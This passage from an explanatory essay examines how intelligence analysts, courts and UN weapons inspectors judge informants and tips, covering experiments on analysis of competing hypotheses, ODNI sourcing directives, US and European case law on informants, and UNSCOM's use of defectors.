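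The same analysts also estimated a probability for each tribe, and Mandel and Dhami published those results in 2018 with Christopher Karvetski. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but they averaged 154% without the method and 177% with it. The average error for each tribe was 21 percentage points without the method and 26 with it. Both differences could be due to chance. The trained analysts were much better at judging which characteristics were informative (an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, compared with 0.17 for the others), but those who judged this best were no more accurate in their tribe probabilities.

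Intelligence analysts rarely get such precise evidence, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used informants. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to decide whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check and two informants with NATO grades. The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers first asked participants what probabilities they attached to the grades, then checked whether their later judgements were consistent with those probabilities.

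The method didn't help. Some cases were mirror images of each other, so participants should have given mirror-image answers. Those using the method were off by 22 points on average, compared with 18 for the others, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Both groups also changed their minds too little. Their answers were on average 13 points away from 50%, but their own estimates of the evidence implied 33.

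The most important result for weighing informants is that participants using the method gave weight to claims they thought had a 50% chance of being true. Such a claim gave them no reason to prefer either hypothesis, but they still scored it in favour of whatever the informant had said, and it had about a third as much effect on the scores as a completely certain claim. An analyst filling in a matrix for the electrician could make the same mistake with any of the five rows of zeros.

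Karvetski and Mandel also summarise work by Martha Whitesmith, who found that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received the evidence. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) predicted a bias towards guilt, but participants with and without the method leaned towards evidence of innocence, and those using it seem to have applied it badly.

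These experiments are few and mostly small, and Mandel was involved in several of them. But Whitesmith and the legal researchers, who worked separately, also found no benefit. More recently, Mandel and a colleague reviewed six experiments, concluded that the method has little or no overall benefit, and advised agencies not to make it compulsory.

### Faults and proposed repairs

Heuer's counting rule seems to borrow from the philosophy of science. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, however many white ones people have seen. But a single observation can rarely disprove a claim about one cement works, because photographs can miss lorries and witnesses can forget. An analyst who ignores supporting evidence will rank a hypothesis with four strong items for it and one strong item against it below one with nothing for it and one weak item against it.

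The scores also depend on how each analyst uses the scale. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count somewhat more heavily against B. All three give each item against A a 1, for a total of 5. The first analyst gives each item against B a 2, so B totals 6 and A wins with the lower score. The second saves the 2 for extreme cases and gives each a 1, so B totals 3 and wins. The third gives two of them a 2 and one a 1, so the hypotheses tie.

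The matrix also handles repeated evidence badly. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, note that judging one row at a time discourages analysts from considering how the rows depend on one another. In an experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, people using the method treated two items that always occurred together as independent, and did so more when the researchers made the link more obvious. With circular reporting, an analyst could enter the same rumour three times as if each entry were separate evidence.

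Britain's Ministry of Defence has its own version, which fixes some of this by counting supporting evidence. Its analysts score from 0 to 4 how likely each item would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. But a hypothesis that makes one item almost impossible loses only four points and can make them up on other items, whereas multiplying the probabilities would almost eliminate it. Analysts could use Bayes' rule instead, though they may need software or training. In another of Mandel's experiments, brief training in the rule raised the share of analysts whose choices always matched their own probabilities from 53% to 83%.

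Other fixes correct analysts' answers afterwards without changing their method. In the tribe experiment, adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the answers of all 50 analysts as well brought the reduction to 61%, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three people. Some of this is a statistical effect, because averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging also helped the analysts' answers put the tribes in the right order, which it did not do for random answers. Having three people judge the electrician's report separately would take little extra work, provided all three are allowed to see it.

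### The defenders' reply

Heuer recommended the method partly for controversial questions on which analysts want to leave "an audit trail" showing what they considered and how they reached their judgement. The CIA's trouble with James Angleton's unwritten theory showed the value of a written record.

The tribe experiment weakens the argument, because nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. Where the researchers could check the untrained analysts, the conclusions always followed from their notes. A reviewer would have learned little from those nine matrices about why the analysts chose as they did, but would have seen the mismatch, and a supervisor could have asked about it. Short written reasons with a probability for each hypothesis would probably be more useful to a reviewer than a table of scores.

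Defenders can also object that real intelligence problems are very different from these puzzles. Dhami, Belton and Mandel reply that a method which doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That seems right for the scoring, but less so for the first step, because the researchers gave everyone the list of hypotheses, which analysts in real cases have to think of themselves. The analysts who believed Curveball might have done better with a column headed "invented to get asylum", but these experiments couldn't show whether the method leads people to add one.

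### Nobody seems to have tested the checklists

No published experiment appears to have tested whether MOM, POP, MOSES and EVE help analysts recognise a planted report. At a National Academies workshop on behavioural techniques for intelligence work, speakers repeatedly said that none of the techniques they presented had been carefully evaluated in the field. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) warns against trusting a method because it is in common use. For example, doctors routinely threaded catheters into the right side of patients' hearts until a rigorous study found that this increased deaths.

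Analysts can't easily learn from experience whether the checklists work, because they seldom find out that a report they rejected was true. A researcher could test the checklists on old cases in which the truth eventually came out, disguising the names and giving the checklists to half the analysts. The cases would have to include genuine sources such as Tolkachev as well as false ones such as GTPROLOGUE, because otherwise a checklist that only made analysts suspicious of everyone would get a perfect score.

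## Rules for describing sources to readers, adopted after 2003

An analyst can complete every checklist and still write only "a reliable source reports", which doesn't tell the reader what the judgement depends on. The CIA admitted in 1995, and again in 2004, that poor descriptions of its sources had misled the people who relied on its reports.

### Two admissions by the CIA

The first admission came out of the inquiry into Aldrich Ames's spying for Moscow. In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, Deutch (1995), then CIA director, said he was most troubled that the agency had not told its readers when sensitive reports came from sources it knew or suspected the KGB controlled. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames* (1995), the agency had sent out 35 reports from Soviet double agents without proper warning, and another 60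 from agents it had doubts about. Three of the 95 went to the president.

CIA rules allowed officers to pass on a double agent's reports if they clearly labeled them as coming from a double agent. This is sensible because the reports show what the opponent wants people to believe. A reader who knows that the KGB approved a report of a powerful new radar can ask why Moscow wanted to advertise it, while a reader without the warning is more likely to believe the report.

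Intelligence officials blamed the secrecy of the CIA's Soviet Division, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Bureau Seen as Conduit for KGB Information* (1995). The division lacked the checks that applied to most other divisions, so a few mid-level officers could leave out the warning. The damage is uncertain. Senator Arlen Specter suggested that the reports had led the Pentagon to waste billions on weapons. Deutch thought their effect was marginal at most, but the CIA had not fully reviewed all the reports.

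The second admission came after the invasion of Iraq, when Jami Miscik, who ran the CIA's analysis, said an internal review had found "cases in which a single source has different source descriptions" (The New York Times, 2004). For example, one report might cite an army engineer and the next a contact with military connections, when both were the same man, so an analyst could mistake one source for two. OODA Loop's *Analysts to Receive Details About Sources* confirms that CIA analysts made this mistake several times with information about Iraq's weapons.

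Changing the description may have helped protect the source, since an opponent who obtained several reports would find it harder to link them. The CIA also routinely withheld details about its agents from its own analysts. Officials told The New York Times that the withheld details included agents' links to exile organisations, which analysts would need to know when judging motive. George Tenet, the CIA's director, ordered an end to the practice and gave his staff 30 days to find a lasting solution.

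### Directives 203 and 206

In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, issued rules for all of them. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysis, and Directive 206 covers how to cite sources.

The current text of Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine "tradecraft" standards. The first is that analysts should properly describe the quality and credibility of their sources. It lists factors they can mention:

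- how accurate, complete and recent the information is
- whether an opponent might be hiding or faking something
- the source's access, expertise, motives and possible bias
- whether anyone has validated the source

The directive's list of factors includes access and motive, which the NATO letter-and-number code does not record. But the directive does not require an analyst to cover every factor, so an incomplete description can still comply.

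The second standard, on uncertainty, ties words to percentages, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. NATO's "likely" covers 60% to 90%, so an 85% chance is "likely" at NATO but "very likely" under the American standard. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because the two measure different things. For example, someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%.

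Analysts must also separate what sources reported from their own assumptions. Under this standard, an analyst who explained away the wall across Curveball's truck route by assuming it was temporary would have had to state that assumption and what would follow if it was wrong. Other standards require analysts to consider alternative explanations and to explain any change from their earlier judgements.

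Directive 206, which ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* sets out, gives analysts four ways to describe their sources.

| Device | What it contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | An endnote with the originator, an identifier, the title, the date and the classification | Compulsory when the text cites a source or a judgement depends on one |
| Source descriptor | A short account of what makes this source more or less credible | Goes in the main text if possible, otherwise in the endnote |
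| Source summary statement | The strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together, and which ones matter most, agree or conflict | Strongly encouraged |
| Appended reference citation | Background material that no judgement depends on | Optional |

An endnote should cite the most original source available. An analyst who finds a claim in another agency's assessment should therefore trace it back to the report it came from, which helps prevent circular reporting. In an emergency, an agency can publish without full sourcing but must reissue the product with full sourcing within 30 days. Public versions omit all sourcing information, so these rules do not help outsiders check a published claim.

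The directive also allows extra standards for new kinds of source, and in 2024 the agencies adopted one for open sources. Analysts can write their own descriptors for most public material, but for secret reports they must take the descriptor from the original report, and must flag and justify any substantial change.

### Rewriting a vague attribution

Suppose an analyst has to report the electrician's story about the cement works, and first writes this:

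> A reliable source reports that the state is hiding missiles beneath a cement works.

The word "reliable" is unjustified, because the man has no record. He described casings, which may not mean complete missiles, and he saw them in March, which says nothing certain about today. A version that follows the directives might read:

> An electrician says he saw four missile casings in an underground hall beneath the cement works in March. He has not reported to us before and has no known expertise in missiles. A payroll record shows that his employer sent him to the works that month, but we cannot confirm that he entered the hall. He wants money and visas. He reached us through a cousin in a neighbouring state that is seeking sanctions, and we cannot rule out that its government influenced his account.

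A summary statement would add that the judgement depends mainly on this one report. It would mention the lifting bracket, which a secret source supports, and the missing lorry. It should probably leave out the new power line, because the directive calls for identifying sources that are "meaningfully corroborative", and a cement works might get a new power line for many innocent reasons.

The analyst then needs a probability. The earlier calculation put the report's chance of being true at 82%, or at 45% if the rival's spies had photographed the casings. Under Directive 203, the first is "very likely" and the second is on the border between "unlikely" and "roughly even chance". The analyst would do best to give both figures and say that they depend on what the rival knows.

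This version is much longer than the original and more dangerous for the electrician. If his firm sent only two men to the works in March, anyone who obtained the document could soon identify him. The analyst might have to write "a tradesman" and leave out the cousin, which would remove the best clue that someone had planted the story. The directive lets agencies adjust sourcing information to fit a document's classification, so readers with less access may get a weaker warning.

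### Mistakes that a compliant descriptor can contain

Directive 206 requires analysts to copy descriptors from the original reports, so if the handler's service describes one man in two ways, the analyst must reproduce both descriptions. The identifiers in the endnotes may not show that he is the same man, because they are meant to help readers find the source material, and two reports from him can have different identifiers. An analyst who knows that several reports come from the same person can best warn readers in a summary statement, but the statement is optional.

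The KGB-controlled reports would have posed a similar problem. An officer willing to hide that a source was a double agent could have supplied a descriptor that covered the source's access and motive without mentioning the KGB.

Evaluators may not notice such errors. Each agency must score samples of its work against the standards, and ODNI runs its own reviews and reports to Congress. But someone reading a finished document can see only whether it has a descriptor, and would need the source's file to check whether the descriptor is true.

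It is also hard for outsiders to learn how well agencies comply. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) criticised the scale that evaluators use, but the document describing that scale did not appear to be public at the time. An analyst who thinks colleagues are breaking the standards can complain within the agency and then to an ombudsman at ODNI, who handles most complaints confidentially.

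### The 2016 assessment of Russian interference

Several public evaluations of one assessment have disagreed. On 30 December 2016 American agencies completed a secret assessment of Russia's interference in that year's presidential election. It concluded that Vladimir Putin wanted to undermine trust in American democracy, damage Hillary Clinton, and help Donald Trump win. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), written by the agency's own analysts, concentrated on the claim that Putin "aspired" to help Trump.

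The assessment cited 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources, but the third claim depended mainly on one highly classified CIA report. The CIA and the FBI still gave the claim "high confidence", which the assessment's annex defined as generally requiring good information from multiple sources. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, chose "moderate confidence" because so few sources supported the claim. The reviewers agreed with the NSA, and they seem clearly right under the annex's definition.

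They also thought the assessment should have said more about the uncertainty over how the information on Putin's intentions was acquired. A key clause in the underlying report was ambiguous, and a senior CIA officer remarked that "five people read it five ways". The assessment also left out some credible reports suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. Most of the other analysts involved first saw the underlying report at or just before the only coordination meeting, on 19 December, so they had little time to question how its source was described.

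The assessment also used Christopher Steele's reports. FBI leaders insisted on including them, although senior CIA officers objected that the reports failed the most basic standards. The agencies compromised by putting a two-page summary in an annex, with a disclaimer that the material had not contributed to the conclusions. But the main text cited the annex as the fourth item supporting the claim about Trump. House Intelligence Committee Democrats cite the CIA review as confirmation that Steele's material played no role in the conclusions. The analysts may have reached their conclusions without it, but a reader who saw the annex listed as support would reasonably have thought otherwise.

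The case for the assessment is stronger than the political argument over the review might suggest. The reviewers did not dispute the quality of the crucial CIA report. They checked the raw intelligence behind the ambiguous clause and found that the assessment's interpretation fitted it best. They praised the note on sources attached to the most secret version, thought much of the sourcing was better than usual, and called the assessment as a whole "defensible". The Senate Intelligence Committee had earlier examined the same version and found no significant problems with its tradecraft, though it noted that some conclusions had more support than others.

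The Senate committee and the CIA reviewers disagreed on whether the same document met professional standards. Politics probably explains part of the difference, but the standards also leave a lot to judgement. Directive 203 sets no minimum number of sources for "high confidence". The reviewers recommended lower confidence for any judgement from a single source, however credible. That would have made the third claim more cautious, but it would also have lowered confidence in information from agents like Oleg Gordievsky, who often reported things nobody else could confirm.

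John Ratcliffe, the CIA director who ordered the review, claimed when he published it that Obama-era officials had "manipulated intelligence". According to The Japan Times, he did not mention that the review backed the original conclusion. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, accused him of encouraging people to rewrite history. WLRN's *Ex-CIA chief issued subpoena in Trump 'grand conspiracy' investigation, lawyer says* (2026) reports that John Brennan, who led the CIA in 2016, is the target of a criminal inquiry into whether he lied to Congress about how the assessment was made. Brennan and his lawyers deny that he lied.

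### Assessments withdrawn in 2026

On 20 February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the CIA to retract or substantially revise 19 of its intelligence products from the past decade. The CIA (2026) said that they did not meet its analytic standards and broke the rule that analysis must be independent of politics. It released redacted versions of three of them, which covered women in violent white extremism, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. Lyngaas (2026), in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*, notes that one of the three dates from each of the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations. Stabile, in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, argues that the analysis of women in extremism was strong and that the CIA withdrew it for political reasons.

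In June the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, rescinded two assessments of "Havana Syndrome", the unexplained illnesses that American diplomats and spies began reporting in Cuba in 2016. The assessments, from 2023 and January 2025, had judged it unlikely, and then very unlikely, that a foreign enemy was responsible. Gabbard's office accused the analysts of leaving out relevant intelligence, suppressing alternative analysis and relying on an ethically flawed medical study, according to Lillis (2026), in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*. If true, these would be serious breaches of Directive 203. But William Burns, the CIA director under Joe Biden, had at first expected to find Russia responsible, and changed his mind as his analysts kept finding no definitive evidence.

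The 2026 withdrawals removed whole assessments over disputed judgements about how analysts had used their evidence, whereas a report from a known fabricator stayed in circulation before the Iraq war. When Gabbard rescinded the two assessments on Havana Syndrome, it was unclear whether anyone would investigate the illnesses again.

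## What courts require of informants and anonymous tips

Intelligence agencies mostly judge their own descriptions of sources. A police officer who wants to search a house based on an informant's information usually has to describe the informant to a judge, who can refuse permission. If the search finds evidence, the defendant's lawyers can challenge that description in court.

Judges ask roughly what an intelligence officer asks, which is how the person knows and whether they are honest. How good the answers must be depends on what the police want to do. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on "probable cause", and courts have developed a graded set of standards around that term. The percentages below are rough averages from a survey of federal judges that the law professor C.M.A. McCauliff published in 1982. Individual judges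 gave very different figures, and courts do not apply the averages as rules.

| What the state wants to do | What it needs | Probability, according to the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ask someone a question, or watch from the street | Nothing | None |
| Stop someone briefly | Reasonable suspicion | About 30% |
| Arrest someone, or search a home | Probable cause | About 45% |
| Convict | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | About 90% |

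### Two questions about an informant

In September 1956 a paid informant named Hereford told Marsh, a federal narcotics agent in Denver, that James Draper had taken the train to Chicago to get heroin. Hereford said Draper would return on the morning of the 8th or the 9th, and described his build, his clothes, his tan zipper bag and his fast walk. On the 9th a man matching this description got off the Chicago train. Marsh arrested him without a warrant and found heroin in his hand.

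In *Draper v. United States* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the arrest. The majority thought Marsh had good grounds to believe Hereford's tip about the heroin, because Hereford's information had always been accurate and Marsh had confirmed everything else in the tip. Justice William Douglas dissented, noting that Marsh did not know how Hereford had reached his conclusion and had not tried to find out. Hereford died four days after the arrest, so nobody could ask him by the time of the court hearing.

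To get a search warrant, two Houston officers swore to a judge that they had "received reliable information from a credible person" and believed there was heroin in a man's home. They found some, and he was sentenced to 20 years. In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the evidence. It held that the judge must be told some of the facts that led the informant to conclude the drugs were there (the "basis of knowledge"), and some of the facts that led the officer to think the informant honest or the information reliable. The basis-of-knowledge requirement goes further than the NATO grading code.

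The justices also saw how easily officers could abuse a weaker rule. In a form of circular reporting, an officer with only a hunch could mention it to a colleague, who could then swear to having heard it from a credible person.

The FBI followed William Spinelli, a suspected bookmaker, on five days and traced him to a St Louis apartment with two telephones. "A confidential reliable informant" had told agents that he took bets on those two numbers. The U.S. Supreme Court still found the warrant invalid in *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), because the agents had given no reason for calling the informant reliable and nothing showed whether the informant had seen Spinelli at work or placed a bet with him. A very detailed tip can make up for a missing explanation of how the informant knew, as the Court thought Hereford's tip had in *Draper v. United States* (1959). But this informant might have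 picked up two telephone numbers from an "offhand remark heard at a neighborhood bar".

### The letter about Lance and Sue Gates

On 3 May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, a suburb of Chicago, received an anonymous handwritten letter about a local couple. The writer claimed that Sue Gates was driving to Florida that day and would leave the car there to be loaded with drugs. Her husband Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it back. The writer also claimed that the couple had over $100,000 worth of drugs in their basement, but gave no indication of how he or she knew any of this.

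A detective learned that Lance Gates had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for 5 May. Federal agents watched him land and go to a motel room registered to Susan Gates. At seven the next morning, he and a woman drove north. A judge issued a warrant on this evidence. Police were waiting when the couple got home, and they found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car and more in the house.

The Illinois courts excluded the evidence because the letter failed both of the *Aguilar* questions. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them and abandoned the two-part test. Judges should now ask whether the "totality of the circumstances" shows "a fair probability" of finding evidence. Strength on one question can make up for weakness on the other. An informant with an exceptional record need not always explain how he got his information, and an informant with doubtful motives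 deserves more weight if he gives a detailed first-hand account.

The majority complained that some lower courts had applied the old test absurdly. In one Texas case, a robber confessed, handed over $800 of the stolen money and told police the gun was in his accomplice's apartment. The court rejected the warrant because the officer had not properly explained how the robber knew about the gun. The majority also thought a strict test would make anonymous tips nearly useless and might tempt police to search without warrants.

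Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought the two questions gave judges something definite to ask, which would help the many judges who were not lawyers. He also argued that if a police officer's bare conclusion can't justify a search, an anonymous stranger's can't either.

Brennan was right that an informant's honesty can't replace knowledge, but the majority was right that the same evidence can help to show both, as a detailed and accurate account often does. Neither side disputed that the letter alone was too weak for a warrant. The letter was enough to prompt a detective to check an airline booking, which needs no probable cause, and what he learned from the booking and the surveillance got him the warrant.

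### What confirmed details prove

Everything the police had confirmed the Gateses doing before the search was legal. The majority said that innocent behaviour can look suspicious in the light of a tip. Justice John Paul Stevens was unconvinced, because many couples drive home from Florida together. He also noted that the letter was wrong about Sue, who was supposed to fly back. In the letter's account one of them was always at home, suggesting that they were guarding something in the basement, but both were over a thousand miles away. The majority replied that it had never required informants to be infallible.

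Justice Byron White had pointed out this weakness in 1969, when he reluctantly joined the decision in *Spinelli*. In his example, an informant reports narcotics in a locked safe and describes the apartment around it, and the manager confirms everything but the contents of the safe. White doubted that this made the report of narcotics much more believable, because the informant might have heard about the safe from someone unreliable.

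Some invented figures for the letter show how much such checks can raise the probability that a tip is true. Suppose the detective thinks there is a 30% chance that the writer knows of real drug dealing, a 20% chance that the writer is a neighbour with a grudge who knows the couple's travel plans but has made up the drugs, and a 50% chance that the writer is a stranger who has made up everything. The travel details would prove correct 90% of the time if the writer knew the couple, and 2% of the time if the writer was a stranger. If they do prove correct, the probability of drug dealing rises from 30% to 59%.

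On these figures, the judge could reasonably issue the warrant. But nearly all the increase comes from ruling out the stranger. The neighbour would get the travel plans right just as often as an honest writer, so the probability can't pass 60% however many more of them the police confirm. To raise it further, the police need evidence of something a drug courier would do and a holidaymaker would not. The couple's 22-hour drive home without a stop was such evidence, as Stevens accepted, but it happened after the judge had signed the warrant.

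### Predicting a journey and describing a shirt

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Alabama v. White* (1990), an anonymous caller told police that Vanessa White would leave a certain apartment at a certain time, in a certain car, and take cocaine to a certain motel. Officers watched her leave, followed her along the most direct route to the motel and stopped her shortly before she reached it. They found marijuana in an attaché case and, later, three milligrams of cocaine in her purse.

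Six of the nine justices thought the tip just good enough for a brief stop, which requires less evidence than a search. Anyone could have described a car parked outside a building, but the U.S. Supreme Court thought that predicting where White would go showed "a special familiarity" with her affairs. In the terms used earlier, a correct description of a parked car has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because a stranger could give it as easily as a friend. If a friend would name the right motel 80% of the time and a stranger 10%, a correct prediction has a ratio of 8.

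That ratio only helps to show that the caller knew White. Stevens, dissenting again, objected that anyone who knew her well enough to hold a grudge could have made the same call. Smith and Jacobs (1996), in *Alabama v. White and Its Progeny*, also questioned whether such a tip should justify stopping a car.

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a particular Miami bus stop had a gun, but made no predictions about what he would do. Officers found a teenager in a plaid shirt there, frisked him and found a gun. Although the tip was correct, all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled that the frisk was unlawful. The Court said a tip must point to the right person and also be "reliable in its assertion of illegality."

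The U.S. Department of Justice had argued that officers could act once they had confirmed the visible facts and had no reason to doubt the tip. Under that rule, anyone who could see a person in the street could have had him frisked. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, warned that the rule would also encourage officers to make up tips. The justices refused to relax the standard for guns, but left open whether a report of a bomb might justify a search without any sign that the caller was reliable. Extreme danger may therefore lower the standard.

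*Florida v. J.L.* differs from *Alabama v. White* because White's caller had shown some inside knowledge, while J.L.'s had described only what anyone could see. The decisions are otherwise hard to reconcile, since the police had not seen Vanessa White do anything illegal either.

### The emergency call in *Navarette*

In August 2008 a driver in northern California called the emergency number, reported that a silver Ford pickup had just run her off the road, and gave its number plate. About a quarter of an hour later an officer saw the truck about 19 miles south. He followed it for about five minutes, saw nothing wrong with the driving, and stopped it anyway. The truck smelled of marijuana, and there were 30 pounds in the back.

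In *Navarette v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court voted five to four to allow a traffic stop based on a caller's report that a driver had run her off the road. The majority treated the caller as anonymous and accepted that she had not predicted what the driver would do, but still found her credible. She was reporting something that had just happened to her, which leaves little time to invent a story, and emergency services can often trace callers, which should discourage lies. The majority also thought that running someone off the road suggested drunk driving.

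Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, doubted that callers know they can be traced. He also thought that a single swerve could have many causes, and that five minutes of good driving was evidence against drunkenness. The last point seems the strongest. The officer had tested the tip's most important implication, that the driver was drunk, and found no sign of it, but the majority gave that result almost no weight.

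### Courts that kept stricter tests

A state can read its own constitution more strictly than the federal one, as Justice White noted in *Gates*. Washington, Massachusetts, New York and Alaska kept the two-part test for their own courts, though Massachusetts softened it by letting police corroboration make up for weakness on either part. Tennessee kept the test until 2017, when its supreme court adopted the approach in *Gates*.

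Canada's Supreme Court took a middle position in *R. v. Debot* (1989). It asks whether the information is compelling, whether the source is credible, and whether the police corroborated the information before the search. Strength on one factor can offset weakness on another. If the source is anonymous or untried, the information must be compelling and corroborated enough to make up for it. The police need not confirm every detail if what they see matches the tip closely enough to rule out an innocent coincidence.

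The last requirement is useful because it directs attention to how unusual the confirmed details are. It doesn't deal with the spiteful neighbour, though, who really does know the details.

### From suspicion to conviction

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Kostovski v. the Netherlands* (1989), it accepted that investigators can rely on anonymous informants but considered it a different matter to convict someone on their statements.

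The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Labita v. Italy* (2000) shows that the standard of evidence can also rise as a detention continues. Italy had held Benedetto Labita in custody for about two years and seven months on the word of one former mafioso. His information came from a man who had died in 1989, who had heard it from another man, also dead. Other former mafiosi did not recognise Labita, and the Italian courts eventually acquitted him. The European judges accepted that an informant's word could justify detention at the start, but held that it counted for less as time passed without supporting evidence. They found that Italy had violated Labita's right to liberty.

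*Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom* (2011) concerned named witnesses whom the defence could not question, though the court has since applied the same approach to anonymous ones. A patient who accused a doctor, Imad Al-Khawaja, of indecently assaulting her died before his trial, and the jury heard her statement. In the other case, the only witness who claimed to have seen Ali Tahery stab a man was too frightened to testify, and the jury heard the witness's statement.

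The judges asked whether there was a good reason for the witness's absence, whether the conviction rested solely or decisively on the witness's statement, and whether other safeguards made up for the disadvantage to the defence. They found Al-Khawaja's trial fair because the patient had told two friends soon after the alleged assault and another woman had described a very similar one. They found Tahery's trial unfair because nothing comparable supported the statement against him.

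### How often informants and tips are wrong

In all seven of the American cases above, from *Draper* to *Navarette*, the police found something illegal. Such cases reach court because defendants ask judges to exclude evidence, and people whom the police search without finding anything have no evidence to exclude. Judges therefore see mostly tips that turned out to be true. Douglas also noted in 1959 that it is hard to enforce a rule that frees someone "caught red-handed".

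Nobody appears to collect national American figures on how often each kind of tip leads to a successful search. The best-known data on stops come from New York, where police stopped people 4.4 million times between January 2004 and June 2012. About 12% of the stops led to an arrest or a summons, and officers found a weapon in 1.5% of the frisks. Both rates are far below the 30% that the average judge had in mind for reasonable suspicion, but they are weak evidence about tips because most of the stops began with an officer's own suspicion.

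A false tip sometimes becomes public because the search ends badly. In January 2019 a Houston woman made false emergency calls about drug use at a neighbour's house. A narcotics officer, Gerald Goines, then swore that an informant had bought heroin there. Officers broke in, killed the couple living there, Dennis Tuttle and Rhogena Nicholas, and found no heroin. The purchase had never happened, and in 2024 a jury convicted Goines of murder. His sworn statement could have satisfied both the two-part test and the *Gates* test, because the informant he invented had first-hand knowledge. Judges rarely meet the informant, so they have to rely on what the officer wrote.

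Data on wrongful convictions are better, but they mostly concern informants who testified at trial, often prisoners who claimed that a cellmate had confessed to them. In 2004 the Center on Wrongful Convictions at Northwestern University found informants in 51 of 111 cases (46%) in which American courts had freed people from death row. The Innocence Project, which uses DNA tests to free prisoners, found them in about 17% of 375 cases up to 2020. The National Registry of Exonerations found jailhouse informants in about 8% of the cases it had recorded by 2015.

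The figures differ partly because the groups counted different things. The registry's 8% covers only informants who were prisoners, and it includes many lesser crimes. Informants may be more common in murder cases, where prosecutors may have few other witnesses and more to offer an informant. None of the figures is an error rate, because nobody counts the informants who testified truthfully. Nobody knows how many wrongful convictions remain undiscovered either, and DNA can expose only those in which the criminal left some behind.

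Some states have responded by requiring corroboration. Texas since 2009 and California since 2012 have barred convictions based on the uncorroborated testimony of a jailhouse informant. In California, the corroborating evidence must connect the defendant with the crime, not just show that the crime took place. One jailhouse informant can corroborate another only if the prosecution shows that the two have not discussed the case.

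## UN weapons inspectors in Iraq and national intelligence, 1991–2003

The United Nations inspectors who went to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War could, on paper, enter any site without notice, so they could test a tip by going there and looking, whereas American police usually have to find some support for an anonymous tip before searching. But the inspectors had no agents of their own, and many of their tips came from governments with strong views about Iraq.

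The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles. Hans Blix, who headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at the time, told the Iraq Inquiry (2010) that his agency had to verify the nuclear part. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had to verify the rest. The Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus ran UNSCOM until 1997, when the Australian diplomat Richard Butler took over.

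### An office for reading tips

UNSCOM had expected to check honest declarations. In an interview for Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (1998), Ekeus estimated that Iraq had declared about a quarter of its missile programme, most of its chemical weapons, and none of its biological or nuclear weapons work. He wrote to governments asking what they knew, and remembered that only the United States answered at first. Scott Ritter, an American who worked for him, recalled in Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998) that about 35 governments had replied. Both men were speaking from memory and had reputations to defend, so their accounts call for some caution.

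UNSCOM hired Ritter, a former Marine intelligence officer, in September 1991 to help set up its Information Assessment Unit in New York. The unit collected photographs from an American U-2 spy plane that flew missions at UNSCOM's request, and compared them with governments' reports and the results of earlier inspections. It then worked out what was missing, and a separate operations unit planned inspections to find it.

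In the early years governments rarely sent raw information. Ekeus found that they sent prepared accounts, often designed to point the inspectors in a particular direction. UNSCOM's best protection against this was its own files, which after several years held more information about Iraq's weapons than those of any single intelligence service. If a defector mentioned a name in passing, an ordinary interviewer might not recognize it, but the inspectors might know where that person had worked.

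Ritter thought defectors became useful only when UNSCOM's experts could question them. His example was Wafiq al-Samarrai, a former deputy head of Iraqi military intelligence, whom American interviewers had not believed. Samarrai reconstructed a five-page Iraqi document from memory. UNSCOM later obtained one of the pages, and it matched. This was strong evidence that he had seen the document and remembered it well, which made his account of the other four pages much easier to believe. Ekeus, however, complained that many defectors could not read maps, and that one might put a turning anywhere between 200 and 1,000 metres along a road.

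### The nuclear documents of September 1991

In 1991 defectors told UNSCOM where Iraq was hiding nuclear papers in central Baghdad. Ekeus and Blix both hesitated because the inspection could endanger the team, but Ekeus decided to go ahead. The inspectors found a huge number of documents, including drawings for a nuclear weapon and data on uranium enrichment. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days and took some of the papers by force, later returning only part of them.

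Ekeus called finding the papers a major coup by the inspectors, "but a coup based upon a tip-off". The defectors' word alone would have proved little to the Security Council. The papers were much better evidence, and the Council could use them without having to trust the defectors.

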